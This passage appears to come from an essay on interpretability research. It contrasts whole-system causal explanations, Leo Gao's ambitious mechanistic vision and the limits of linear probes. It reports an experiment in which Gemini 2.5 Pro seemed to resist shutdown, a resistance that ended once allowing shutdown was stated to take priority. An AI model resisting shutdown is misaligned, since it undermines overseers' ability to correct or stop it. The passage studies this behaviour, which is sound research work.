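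One of their examples needed no access to the network's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro had seemed to resist shutdown in an experiment, which some people took as a sign of self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction had priority. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. This is a good causal explanation in Woodward's sense. It concerns the whole system, so it falls outside Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of the field, but it is no less useful.

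Leo Gao defends the larger aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) by comparing it to debugging a computer program. A programmer can often make a symptom disappear without knowing its cause, but the fault may then return in another form. Someone who understands the mechanism can predict where else the fault will cause trouble. His team's work on a bracket-counting model supports this, because the researchers predicted an error they had not yet observed. But that model is tiny, and nobody has shown that it is practical to understand a large one in the same depth.

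The practical approach is better suited to problems researchers can already describe. Training a linear probe to detect harmful requests requires examples of them, and a checkable task requires someone to know the right answer. Neither helps much with a tendency nobody has thought to look for, which is what worries Amodei most.
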